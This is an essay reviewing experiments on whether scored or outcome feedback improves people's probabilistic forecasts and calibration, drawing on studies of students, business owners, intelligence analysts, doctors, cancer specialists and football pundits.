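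The lecture raised discrimination on the hard slides by about one standard deviation more than no feedback did, but left the students seven points more overconfident on the easy ones. In the table, average confidence (accuracy plus overconfidence) rose about equally on both sets, by about 15 points on the hard slides and 14 on the easy ones, while accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard slides and only 7 on the easy ones. Stone and Opel think students expected the handout's rules to settle most cases because it stated them without qualification. They consider the students' reaction reasonable, because nobody had told the students how much they had learned.

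The lecture also improved the overall Brier score more than the chart did. On the hard slides, the score improved by 0.054 after the lecture, 0.029 after the chart and 0.013 with no feedback. The chart figure assumes a final score of 0.2639, which the other figures in the same table imply, although the article prints 0.2593. Most of the improvement with no feedback came from the second batch of slides, which was less uncertain because its mix of earlier and later works was more lopsided. Subtracting the full 0.013 leaves an improvement of about 0.016 for the chart and 0.040 for the lecture. On the easy slides, the chart group's score improved less than the untreated group's.

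With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a small gain in discrimination from the chart. The estimates show no sign of one, though, because the untreated group's discrimination improved more than the chart group's on both sets of slides. The students also kept their charts and notes during the second test, so we don't know how long either lesson would have lasted.

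### The experiment that found the opposite

Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988), in *Performance feedback improves the resolution of confidence judgments*, found that personal feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel think the method produced this result. In the other experiments people chose between two answers, but here they had to come up with their own answers to general-knowledge questions and then say how likely each was to be right. The analysis left out unanswered questions, more than a third of the total, so each person contributed few judgements.

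Stone and Opel suggest that feedback made people anxious about being judged, and that they responded by using more of the probability scale. Using more categories raises the discrimination score even when people have learned nothing. Suppose someone answers 30 questions, gets 60% right, and has no idea which ones. Sorting the answers into *k* groups at random gives, on average, a measured discrimination of

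(*k* − 1) ÷ 30 × 0.6 × 0.4

Chance alone adds 0.016 to this measure with three groups and 0.040 with six. The difference is more than half the lecture's gain in Stone and Opel's experiment. Chance inflates measured calibration error in the same way, which would fit with Sharp and colleagues finding no improvement in calibration.

Stone and Opel reasonably offer this as a plausible explanation, but it doesn't rule out another. In this experiment, Sharp and colleagues measured how well people could sort their own good answers from their bad ones, which is different from discriminating between outside events. A doctor who gives some babies a 75% chance of being boys and others 25% may be discriminating well between boys and girls. But if we ask the same doctor for the chance that each guess is right, the reply is 75% every time, and the measured discrimination is zero. Someone might conceivably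 learn from a report to sort their answers better without learning more about the subject, for example by noticing that half-remembered names are usually wrong.

Later evidence hasn't supported the finding. When Bornstein and Zickafoose told people about their overconfidence, confidence fell, but neither calibration nor discrimination improved. People can reduce their average confidence by lowering every rating a little, including their confidence in answers they got right.

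### What people learn from seeing the answers

Stone and Opel's chart didn't show students which slides they had got wrong, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also withheld the answers from their trainees. Real forecasters find out what happened, which gives them information that a score leaves out. Seeing both outcomes and scores might therefore teach them more than scores alone.

Feedback often doesn't add knowledge. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) gave people a problem in which the usual mistake is base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. People kept making the mistake even though feedback on the results was informative enough to reveal the better answer.

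Niu and Harvey had more success with inflation. In their first experiment, people saw ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries, forecast the next year's figure, and gave the chance that their forecast was within 20% of the truth. Half learned the actual figure after each of the first ten countries, and nobody learned it for the last ten. Niu and Harvey analysed 87 people after excluding outliers.

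People's inflation forecasts were too high, and seeing the outcomes almost halved this overshoot. The improvement lasted through the final ten countries, after the feedback had stopped. But the forecasts also became more scattered, and the average size of the error didn't change. Niu and Harvey suspect that people who saw how much inflation varies began to imitate that variation in their forecasts.

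Feedback can reduce a person's average overshoot without making their forecasts much more accurate, if it also increases their scatter. Mean squared error is the square of the average overshoot plus the square of the scatter. Suppose someone overshoots by 0.6 points on average with a scatter of 0.8, for a total of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00. If feedback halves the overshoot to 0.3 but raises the scatter to 0.95, the total is 0.09 + 0.90 = 0.99. A group could still benefit, because averaging people's forecasts reduces scatter but not a shared overshoot. The average of ten such people, if their scatter is independent, would have a squared error of 0.42 without feedback and 0.18 with it.

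Niu and Harvey's second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, gave some people feedback after every forecast, some after every second one and some after every fifth. The average overshoot was a third higher without feedback than with it, but more frequent feedback didn't reduce it further, and summaries of several results worked no better than single results. Niu and Harvey think the one useful thing people learned from the outcomes was that their forecasts ran high, and that one or two outcomes were enough to learn it. They suggest that a plain warning might work as well.

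There is some doubt about what people learned from the feedback. Inflation fell between 2018 and 2019 in 14 of the 20 countries, so the ten outcomes may have taught people about 2019 in particular. Niu and Harvey reply that forecasts would have drifted downwards during the feedback rounds if people had been slowly noticing the pattern, and they didn't. But if people noticed it after one or two outcomes, there wouldn't be much drift. Someone who applied that lesson in 2021, when inflation rose sharply in many countries, would have forecast worse because of it.

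Feedback also lowered overconfidence, by about nine points in the first experiment and four or five in the second. The drop was the same for easy and hard countries, so people got no better at telling which of their forecasts were likely to be right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained group had shown the same pattern. Even with feedback, the average Brier score was about 0.30, worse than saying 50% every time.

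Niu and Harvey conclude from earlier experiments that telling people the outcomes reduces overconfidence when the questions all concern one kind of thing, such as the sizes of cities, but not when they cover mixed general knowledge. Martin and Mandel asked only about the populations of urban areas, yet neither outcomes nor scores helped. They used a scoring rule that they hoped people would find more intuitive than the usual ones. People who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views were better calibrated, but that willingness didn't predict who improved.

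Some results suggest that feedback can add knowledge. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (1995), calibration improved in every group that got feedback, but skill improved only among people who got an overall score with detailed calibration information and people who saw outcomes in the same format as their forecasts. Forecasting researchers usually measure skill as a score against a baseline, which better calibration alone can raise. However, people who got a bare report of outcomes became better calibrated without becoming more skilful, so something more than calibration may have changed in the other groups.

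The Monkey Cage's *Two Lessons for Improving Forecasts* (2012) describes an experiment by Kelsey Woerner, a Dartmouth undergraduate, that compared the two kinds of information. For four weeks, 308 people forecast the Dow Jones index, the US unemployment rate, the president's approval rating and the price of oil. One group learned how often changes of various sizes had happened in the previous year. Another learned how far off its own forecasts had been the week before. Both did better than a control group, by 10 or 15%. But people who remember last week's forecast for one of these quantities and learn how far off it was can work out the latest value. It is therefore hard to tell whether the second group improved by learning about its own errors or about the quantities it was forecasting.

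### Learning how noisy the world is

Ranges make it harder still to separate new knowledge from corrected confidence, because the right width depends on how much the quantity being forecast varies. If a series is twice as noisy as someone assumes, their 80% ranges will contain the outcome only about 48% of the time. They can fix this by widening all their ranges or by learning to judge how noisy a series is.

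In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, Bolger and Önkal-Atay found that forecasters improved mainly by learning to judge the noise in each series. The new series differed in noise, so a single correction wouldn't have fitted them all.

This is the most encouraging evidence that feedback can teach more than caution, since people learned something about the series. But the setting was favourable because people could see the noise in the past values. Each new series also gave them another chance to use what they had learned, whereas the finance chiefs got only one new outcome a year.

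### Business owners and their own sales

Laboratory subjects may not care much about art slides or the inflation of unnamed countries, but business owners have every reason to care about their own sales. For *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) worked with a large US payments company to collect 18,060 sales forecasts from 6,594 firms over five years. The median firm had two employees, and nearly all the forecasts came from the founder or chief executive. Each owner forecast the next three months' sales through the payments company, whose records then showed the actual figure. Forecasts within 10% of that figure won a prize.

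Only 18% won. The average forecast was 16% too high, and owners who overestimated in one survey tended to do so in the next. Repeating the last quarter's figure would have won slightly more often.

Bloom and colleagues then ran four randomised trials inside the survey. In one, they asked owners to look up their recent sales on the company's dashboard just before forecasting. In another, they varied the prize from nothing to $400. A third trained owners by having them predict the next quarter's sales for up to ten imaginary firms and showing them a suggested answer after each prediction. The suggestion put about half the weight on the latest quarter and a sixth on each of the three before it, so a firm with sales of 60, 90, 90 and then 120 would get a forecast of 100. The fourth asked owners to think through good and bad scenarios before forecasting.

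| Treatment | Average overestimate | Mean squared error | Forecasts within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up past sales | 3.7 points lower (from 11.0) | 0.097 lower (from 0.676) | 2.0 points more (from 17.2%) |
| Each extra $100 of prize | 1.9 points lower (from 10.9) | no clear change | 0.9 points more (from 16.1%) |
| Forecasting training | no clear change | 0.060 higher, borderline (from 0.630) | no clear change |
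| Thinking through scenarios | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

Bloom and colleagues measure noise by the mean squared error. This also includes the average overestimate, but that accounts for only about 3% of the total, so money could remove most of the bias without making the forecasts much better. At the top prize of $400, the average overestimate fell by around three-quarters. Owners evidently knew they were being optimistic, or could suspect it when money was at stake. But most of the error came from individual owners forecasting far too high or far too low, and being a little less hopeful didn't fix that.

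Looking at the sales figures, a form of environmental feedback, took about 45 seconds and reduced both the bias and the noise in owners' forecasts. But owners whom Bloom and colleagues had prompted to use the dashboard did no better in the next survey, usually about six months later. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since people who trust their own judgement see no reason to look anything up. The effect of the prizes didn't carry over either.

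During the training, the owners' errors on the imaginary firms fell by about half between the first exercise and the last, so they had learned the rule. But their forecasts of their own sales were no more accurate than anyone else's. They may have thought that a formula for imaginary firms didn't apply to a business they knew well.

None of the four treatments told owners about their own past errors, as scored feedback would. Among the 457 firms that made eight or more forecasts, a lasting tendency to forecast too high or too low accounted for 30% of the variation in errors. With so few forecasts per firm, chance alone would produce about 11%, so the real share is probably closer to a fifth. An owner whose forecasts usually run 40% high could gain a good deal from learning that, without learning anything new about their customers.

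But the owners did get crude outcome feedback, since after each survey they either received the prize or didn't. In the eighth survey, Bloom and colleagues asked them how likely they were to win. The average answer was about 63%, more than three times the real rate, even though many had already failed to win several times.

### Telling shading from knowledge

People can learn from a score alone how far to trust their own certainty. In the experiments where this worked, one or two score reports were enough, and the correction worked as long as later questions were about as hard as the earlier ones. There is no convincing evidence that people learn which events are more likely from a score alone. For that they need facts about the subject, and a person who gets the facts without a score may become more overconfident.

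Calibration also seems to transfer to new subjects better than discrimination does. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained language models with a scoring rule that, like Brier's, rewards honest probabilities. Both calibration and discrimination improved, but only the improvement in calibration carried over to subjects outside the training.

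A better experiment with people would compare forecasters who saw their scores with forecasters who got no feedback but whose forecasts were corrected by formula. The researchers would use each uncoached forecaster's early record to work out how overconfident they were, then adjust their later forecasts to correct for it. If the forecasters who saw their scores did no better than these adjusted forecasts, they had learned from the scores only what a formula could correct. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* uses a similar check. Before comparing people's judgements from before and after training, it fits a model that undoes any uniform shift towards or away from 50%, so that only a change in how people told the cases apart would remain. The one group whose calibration improved cut its calibration error from 0.063 to 0.041, but its discrimination didn't improve by clearly more than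 the other groups'.

The groups would also have to be much bigger. By a common rule of thumb, detecting an effect a third the size of the art history lecture's takes about 140 people per group, five times as many as Stone and Opel had.

Scores might add knowledge indirectly by prompting forecasters to read about what they got wrong, but a short experiment can't test that. Stone and Opel's students went from the chart to the next batch of slides with no chance to study art history in between. The football forecasters had a week between sessions, long enough to study the teams, but even those who got reports on their discrimination got no better at picking winners.

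## Do the gains carry over to professional judgement?

The business owners in Bloom and colleagues' trial learned a forecasting rule on imaginary firms, but it didn't help them forecast their own sales. Employers who pay for calibration training hope that practice on quiz questions will improve their staff's judgements at work. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's quiz training carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others, and all of these were laboratory tasks. Researchers have since tested similar training with intelligence analysts, and feedback with doctors from interns to cancer specialists.

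### A four-hour course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, evaluated a commercial course at the request of a Canadian intelligence organisation that had already used it. The course, from Hubbard Decision Research, has six online video modules and takes three to four hours. Trainees answer 200 general-knowledge questions in six tests. After each test they see the correct answers and how their accuracy compares with their confidence.

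The course also teaches two techniques. In the equivalent bet, a trainee who feels 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and winning $1,000 by spinning a wheel with an 80% chance of success. Someone who would rather spin the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the figure until the two bets seem equally good. In the premortem, trainees assume their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust the answer.

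Seventy analysts from across the Canadian government, with an average of five years' experience in intelligence, completed the study. About a week before the course, each judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities had more people, and gave a confidence from 50% to 100% for each answer. They also gave ranges for the populations of 20 cities, aiming for 90% of the ranges to contain the true figure. A few days after the course, they answered new questions that Kelly and Mandel had matched to the first set.

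The ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better after it. On the true-or-false statements, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more so after it. The table gives approximate figures for each task, calculated from the averages and test statistics that Kelly and Mandel report.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| 90% ranges that contained the true figure | 38% | 74% |
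| True-or-false answers that were correct | 80% | 76% |
| Average confidence in true-or-false answers | 70% | 62% |

Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made the analysts less confident in general, without making them better at judging when they were likely to be right. Analysts who had gained that skill would have widened their ranges and raised their confidence in the true-or-false answers. The course materials also encourage caution. They warn repeatedly about overconfidence, their tables include two degrees of it but only one of underconfidence, and in the premortem analysts look only for reasons to doubt an answer. The course would have looked highly effective in a test of ranges alone and harmful in a test of true-or-false statements alone.

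They also argue that the analysts who improved most on one task weren't the ones who improved most on the other. This is weaker evidence, because each analyst answered only 20 questions of each kind. With so few, chance alone typically moves a person's share of correct answers by about nine percentage points, which could easily hide a link between the two changes. If the course made some analysts much more cautious and others only a little, a general loss of confidence should also have produced such a link.

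The improvement in the ranges may also be less useful than it looks. Kelly and Mandel counted whether each range contained the true population, so a range of one person to ten billion would have counted as a success. The course told trainees to start with extremely wide ranges, and one analyst consistently gave figures well above ten billion, more than the world's population. The results were much the same without that analyst, but the measure still can't distinguish a well-judged range from one too wide to be useful.

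Every analyst took the course, so there was no control group. Some of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice, or from knowing that the researchers were looking for improvement. The gain on the ranges was more than one standard deviation, which is a lot to attribute to a second attempt, so the course probably caused most of it. The decline on the true-or-false statements was only about a third of a standard deviation, and slightly harder questions in the second test could have produced it. The evidence that the course did harm is therefore weaker than the evidence that it helped with ranges.

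Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts on city populations, so they didn't measure how the course affected intelligence reports. They point out that real assessments are harder, and argue that a course that can't reliably improve calibration on simple questions is unlikely to do so on difficult ones. Earlier studies give a more specific reason for concern. Mandel and Barnes checked more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found underconfidence, which was greatest where analysts were likely to feel most accountable and hedging would make them harder to blame.

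A course that lowers confidence would make underconfident analysts' forecasts worse. Suppose an analyst's judgements are right 80% of the time. Compared with saying 80%, saying 70% worsens the analyst's Brier score by 0.01, and saying 62% worsens it by 0.032. However, a 1975 study found that US analysts were slightly overconfident when forecasting military events. Kelly and Mandel advise organisations to find out whether their own experts are overconfident or underconfident before choosing a course.

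The ease of the questions, rather than the analysts' profession, may explain some of their underconfidence on the quiz, but it doesn't seem to explain all ten points. People are often underconfident on questions they find easy, and the analysts got 80% right, while people in an earlier experiment got about 69% of the same true-or-false questions right. However, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that their untrained group would have been neither over- nor underconfident when getting 78% right, which is close to the analysts' score.

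### Scores and apps without a trainer

The Hubbard course combined scores with several hours of advice. Martin and Mandel wanted to know whether scores alone could work, because the methods known to work usually need long sessions with an experienced trainer, which are impractical for large numbers of people.

Martin and Mandel used the Practical scoring rule, a modified version of the logarithmic rule, hoping that a more intuitive score would help people learn. The logarithmic rule penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who says 90% loses 0.11 if right and 2.30 if wrong, and someone who says 100% and is wrong loses an infinite amount. A beginner might find such penalties hard to learn from. Greenberg (2018) argues in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* that a scoring rule for practice should reward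 honest probabilities but also needs other qualities. Neither of Martin and Mandel's experiments showed any gain in calibration.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had better results with an app that also needed no trainer. Although the training was not specific to football, its more challenging version modestly reduced students' overconfidence in their forecasts of college football games and improved their calibration and Brier scores. The researchers called the result only a "proof of concept" because the effect was small.

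| | Kelly and Mandel | Martin and Mandel | Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 intelligence analysts | 610 and 871 participants | 153 business students |
| Training | 3–4 hours of videos, advice and scored tests | Scores and a summary after each block of questions | Under 30 minutes on an app |
| Test | City populations, a few days later | City populations, during the training | Football games over 11 weeks |
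| Comparison | The same people before and after | Control group and outcome-feedback group | Matched students |
| Result | Better ranges, more underconfidence on true-or-false questions | No improvement | Modest improvement |

The two studies of city populations disagree less than they seem to, since neither found better calibration when people compared two cities. The analysts' large gain came when they gave ranges, and Martin and Mandel didn't test ranges. People are usually much further off with ranges, so simple advice to widen them can make a big difference.

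The football result is harder to reconcile with Martin and Mandel's. Football games are difficult to predict, so the students may have had more overconfidence to correct, and they had weeks to apply the lesson. But the students who improved may have been more motivated in ways that the matching missed, and Martin and Mandel's experiments were several times larger and had proper control groups. Their failure to find an effect is therefore better evidence about scores. However, the football study is the only one of the three that tested the training on real future events, which is what an employer would care about.

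The evidence is stronger that training can improve forecasts of real events. Moore and colleagues found that it reduced overconfidence in the geopolitical tournaments. But the trained forecasters received advice on how to forecast, and both they and the untrained forecasters saw their scores, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of scored feedback.

### Why doctors seldom find out

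Doctors routinely judge probabilities, usually without stating them. A doctor who tells a coughing patient that it's only a cold may never learn whether that was right. The patient may recover, go to another doctor, or end up in a hospital where someone else makes the diagnosis. Treatment can also hide mistakes. Most sore throats clear up within about a week, so a patient who takes an antibiotic usually gets better whether or not they needed it.

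*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) notes that clinicians rarely get feedback on their diagnoses, especially the wrong ones, and that many take the lack of feedback to mean they were right.

The outcomes doctors do see can be misleading. Suppose 100 patients come to a clinic with a cough, and ten have pneumonia. Twenty of the 100 have crackling sounds in their chests, including six of those with pneumonia. The doctor X-rays only these 20, finds the six cases, and sends everyone else home. To the doctor, it looks as if only patients with crackles have pneumonia, but four of the 80 without crackles had it too.

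A score that covered only the 20 patients with X-rays wouldn't expose the doctor's mistaken belief about the other 80, whose results the doctor never sees. The doctor could give each of the 20 a 30% chance of pneumonia and be perfectly calibrated on them.

Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981), in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, found that incomplete feedback misled doctors at an outpatient clinic. The doctors relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order them for every patient who had it. They favoured the signs typical of the cases their X-rays had found, although the signs typical of all pneumonia cases predicted the disease better. The feedback encouraged them to keep ordering X-rays for the wrong patients.

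The same thing can happen to a whole profession. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how past diagnoses become the evidence for later ones. If doctors often miss mild cases of a disease, records will make it look rarer and more severe than it is, and doctors who learn from those records will keep missing the mild cases.

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead examined how doctors estimated the chance of pneumonia while treating patients. The doctors overestimated it, but they recognised which symptoms were more telling than others and seemed to take proper account of how common pneumonia was. They had useful knowledge but gave probabilities that were too high, which is the kind of error scored feedback is best suited to correcting.

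Long experience without scored feedback doesn't seem to correct errors in estimating probabilities. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) surveyed 414 family doctors in Istanbul, who had worked for 17 years on average. They read descriptions of patients and estimated the chance of disease before any test. Their median estimate for breast cancer was 10%, while the research evidence pointed to 0.2%. For cervical and colorectal cancer it was 5%, compared with 0.01% and 0.06% in the evidence. These median estimates were at least fifty times too high, though the cases were written scenarios and people find very small probabilities awkward to state.

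### Feedback for doctors in training

In an experiment, trainee doctors can get the prompt, complete feedback on their diagnoses that a clinic doesn't provide. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which 69 first-year general-practice trainees each diagnosed 12 written cases and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 9. After every case, one randomly assigned group compared their diagnosis with the correct one, while the other group wasn't shown it.

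The cases were difficult, and the doctors got only about 42% right. Feedback didn't significantly improve calibration. On average, doctors who had seen the answers were slightly less confident when they were wrong (5.1, against 5.3 without feedback) and much less confident when they were right (5.9, against 6.5). Feedback thus narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong diagnoses, whereas a better sense of their own accuracy would have widened it. The drop on correct cases was statistically significant, but Kuhn and colleagues analysed those cases separately only after the main comparison had found no significant effect.

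Kuhn and colleagues suspect that seeing their own mistakes made the doctors more cautious about everything. Kelly and Mandel think much the same happened to the analysts. In an earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues, the same kind of feedback improved doctors' calibration, but the cases were easy. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that those doctors may simply have settled on a high level of confidence that suited easy cases.

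Staal and colleagues found larger benefits among Dutch medical interns diagnosing chest X-rays. Each X-ray showed one of four conditions or nothing abnormal. The interns practised on 20 X-rays. One group got no feedback, a second learned whether each diagnosis was right, and a third also saw an explanation of how to recognise the correct diagnosis. All the interns then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

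| In the final test | No feedback (45 interns) | Told right or wrong (38) | Told why (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Over- or underconfidence | 8 points over | 1 point under | 4 points under |

Even being told only "right" or "wrong" raised the interns' accuracy by 16 points. Most forecasting experiments have found smaller gains from outcome feedback. The likely reason for the difference is that the interns saw the same five diagnoses repeatedly, four times each during practice and twice each in the test, and a collapsed lung looks much the same from one patient to the next. Kuhn's doctors saw 12 different conditions once each, so learning that one patient had Bell's palsy didn't help them spot heart failure in another.

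Staal and colleagues report that feedback also improved calibration, which they measured by how closely the interns' confidence followed their accuracy. Their table suggests this happened because accuracy rose to meet the interns' confidence, which had started out too high. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns became better at judging their own diagnoses. Feedback didn't improve calibration on difficult X-rays, but the test included only two of those. The interns also took the test immediately after practising, so we don't know how much they would have remembered a month later.

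In *Comparing Methods of Learning Clinical Prediction from Case Simulations* (Tape, Kripal and Wigton, 1992), sixty medical students used five risk factors to estimate patients' risk of dying from heart disease. They were tested on 40 real patients' records before and after working through 173 simulated patients. Some students saw the correct probability for each simulated patient, feedback that working doctors never get, and their calibration and discrimination improved markedly. Others saw how much weight they had given each risk factor and how much they should have given it, and did no better than students with no feedback.

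Telling forecasters the correct probability is much more informative than telling them the outcome. A student who is told that a patient's risk is 20% can immediately compare it with their own estimate. But researchers can supply that number only when they already have a good formula for the risk, and a doctor who had the formula could use it instead of estimating the risk.

### Cancer specialists and clinical trials

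Some medical forecasts can be checked against a definite outcome, such as whether a trial of a new drug meets its main goal. Research funders would like to know in advance which trials will succeed. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) tested whether feedback could improve specialists' predictions. They randomly assigned 148 experts in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma to a training group or a control group. The training group predicted the results of five recently completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. Both groups then made a total of 1,217 forecasts on 25 trials that were still running.

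| | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Calibration index (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The discrimination measure is the chance that a successful trial got a higher forecast than a failed one, and by that measure the specialists knew something useful about which treatments would work. Doussau and colleagues had expected them to do worse, because earlier research suggested that experts couldn't predict trial results at all.

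Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing scored feedback on professionals forecasting real events in their own field, and it had a control group. But five past trials are too few to show experts much about their calibration. If an expert gives five trials a 60% chance each, the share that succeed will typically differ from 60% by about 22 points through luck alone. The experts were also well calibrated to begin with, so they had little to correct. The result is good evidence against a brief exercise of this kind, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the same experts received a score every year throughout their careers.

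Longer feedback on real cases hasn't always worked either. In a two-year study, *How good are clinicians in predicting the presence of Pseudomonas spp. in diabetic foot infections?*, doctors predicted whether infected feet contained Pseudomonas bacteria. The researchers presented interim results to the staff twice, but accuracy didn't improve after either presentation or as the staff spent more time seeing patients for the study.

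### Five years of sore throats

Of the medical examples, diagnosing sore throats is the most like forecasting the weather. Most sore throats are viral, but a few are streptococcal infections, which antibiotics treat. A doctor can take a swab, learn by the next day whether streptococcus has grown from it, and soon see another patient with the same complaint.

Shank and Powell (1984), in *A Five-Year Experience With Throat Cultures*, followed doctors at a family practice in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, who took a swab from every patient with a sore throat and recorded whether they thought the infection was streptococcal. Judged by the cultures, the doctors were wrong 12% of the time when they said it wasn't streptococcal and 69% of the time when they said it was. Of the 3,982 cultures, 16% were positive, so a doctor who always said "not streptococcal" would have been right about 84% of the time, compared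 with about 74% for the doctors in the study.

The doctors got regular reports comparing their diagnoses with the culture results, but Shank and Powell found no consistent improvement over five years among either the residents or the senior doctors who taught them. The senior doctors, who had left medical school 17 years earlier on average, were wrong in 58% of their streptococcal diagnoses, compared with 70% for residents. Shank and Powell suggest that this advantage takes more than five years to develop.

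This may be weaker evidence against feedback than it seems. The outcomes were prompt and the doctors saw thousands of them, but sore throats may not offer much to learn. Earlier researchers had failed to find any combination of signs that reliably identified a streptococcal infection. The best single sign, swollen neck glands, came with a positive culture only 49% of the time. Some healthy children carry the bacterium, so a positive culture doesn't always mean it caused the illness.

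The doctors also had to choose between two labels and never stated a probability, so the study could measure whether they got better at telling the two kinds of sore throat apart, but not whether their confidence became more realistic. Doctors who had learned from feedback that only 31% of their streptococcal diagnoses were right might still have given the same patients that label, because missing an infection that needed treatment seemed worse than a false alarm. The study could not have detected that kind of learning.

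### Better estimates, the same prescriptions

Later trials did ask doctors for probabilities. A grant listed on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a programme of computer feedback on simulated patients, a lecture, and continuing feedback from real patients. In *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* (1990), 11 experienced doctors at student health services attended a one-hour lecture and three computer sessions, and learned each month what percentage of throat cultures had come back positive. Their predictions for simulated patients improved. *Controlled Trial Using Computerized Feedback to Improve Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Poses, 1992) found a similar approach promising with 14 experienced doctors. The computer feedback taught them a rule for working out the chance of a streptococcal infection.

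The training also affected doctors' judgements about real patients. Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995), in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, re-examined data from a controlled trial at two university health services. Doctors in Pennsylvania were trained to improve their probability estimates, and doctors in Nebraska heard a standard lecture. Before the training, the Pennsylvania doctors greatly overestimated the chance that a sore throat was streptococcal. Afterwards they overestimated it much less, while the Nebraska doctors' estimates hardly changed.

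This study gives the clearest sign, among those of professionals, that training can carry over to work, but it can't show that scores caused the improvement. Doctors in programmes like this learned a diagnostic rule and, at least in the 1990 study, how often cultures came back positive. Someone who believes that half of all sore throats are streptococcal, then learns that the figure is one in ten, can make much better estimates without ever seeing a score. The study also compared two clinics in different states, so other differences between them could have contributed.

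Poses and colleagues wanted to know whether better estimates would lead to fewer unnecessary antibiotics. The Pennsylvania doctors prescribed antibiotics to 100 of 290 patients (34.5%) before the training and 90 of 225 (40%) after it. The increase could easily be chance, but there was no sign of the fall that more realistic estimates might have produced.

One possible reason is that doctors will prescribe at a modest probability of infection. A doctor who treats anyone with more than a 15% chance of infection will still treat a patient whose estimated chance falls from 60% to 25%. Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* found, in a study of pneumonia, that most doctors seemed to have such a cutoff, above which they acted as though the patient had the disease, and that the cutoffs varied widely between doctors. Training that changes only the estimates leaves those cutoffs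 alone, so two doctors who now agree that a patient's chance is 25% may still make opposite decisions. In Pennsylvania, the differences between doctors' prescribing habits were no smaller after the training.

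## Do public records make pundits and platform forecasters more accurate?

Unlike the doctors and analysts in those trials, who learned their results in private, football pundits and users of forecasting websites build up records that strangers can check. This might lead them to work harder or drop claims they can't defend, but it might also teach them to say whatever is likely to look good afterwards. Moore and colleagues thought that expecting to be scored had helped make the Good Judgment Project's forecasters careful from the start, so a public record could improve forecasts even if nobody learned from past mistakes.

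### Football pundits

For years the former Liverpool player Mark Lawrenson predicted almost every Premier League match for the BBC. *Forecasting Football* (2016), a blog analysis, covers 1,856 of his predictions over five seasons. He picked the right result (home win, away win or draw) 51% of the time. Someone who always picked the bookmakers' favourite would have been right 53% of the time.

Lawrenson's picks were more valuable than that comparison suggests, because about a third of the time he went against the favourite. A £1 bet on each of his predictions, at the best of four bookmakers' odds, would have made £105 over the five seasons. The same bets on the favourites would have lost £47. When the blogger shuffled Lawrenson's picks between matches 10,000 times, only 156 of the shuffles made more than £105, so he probably had real skill.

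The bets would have lost money in his first season and made money in each of the next four, which is slight evidence of learning, though his most profitable season was the second. Luck alone would typically move a season's profit by £20 or more, about as much as his average profit of £21. It would also move his share of correct results by about 2.6 percentage points. Any plausible improvement would therefore be hard to see in one man's record.

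Lawrenson may not have had much feedback to learn from, either. In the version of the contest described in BBC Sport's *Premier League predictions*, he got one point for a correct result and three for an exact score, and competed against a different guest each week. One weekend he got seven of ten results right and still lost to a television presenter. A pundit who picks a home win gets the same point whether the home side's chance was 50% or 90%, so the tally can't reveal overconfidence.

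Swan, in *Mark Lawrenson has predicted Liverpool to go unbeaten*, pointed out that Lawrenson's weekly picks had Liverpool, his old club, unbeaten for three seasons in a row. A strong team is the favourite in most of its matches, so anyone who picks the most likely result each time will predict fewer defeats than the team suffers. The picks therefore don't by themselves show that Lawrenson remained biased towards his old club despite years of public scoring.

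Professional knowledge seems to help. Butler, Butler and Eakins (2020), in *Expert performance and crowd wisdom*, compared former players with laypeople over three Premier League seasons. The former players forecast better, and bets on their predictions made money, while bets on the laypeople's predictions lost it. The former players knew the game long before anyone scored their predictions, so their lead is weak evidence about whether scoring helps. University of Reading forecasters also found Lawrenson hard to beat, reporting in *what a weekend* (2018) that their model had outscored him only about 35% of the time in testing.

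Combining pundits' forecasts improves accuracy even if no pundit learns anything. According to *Pundit Consensus Forecasts* (2017), Lawrenson and another television pundit, Paul Merson, agreed on about 63% of matches. Their success rate was 51% overall and 60% when they agreed, which implies that each was right about 36% of the time when they disagreed. Some of the matches they agreed on were presumably just easier to predict.

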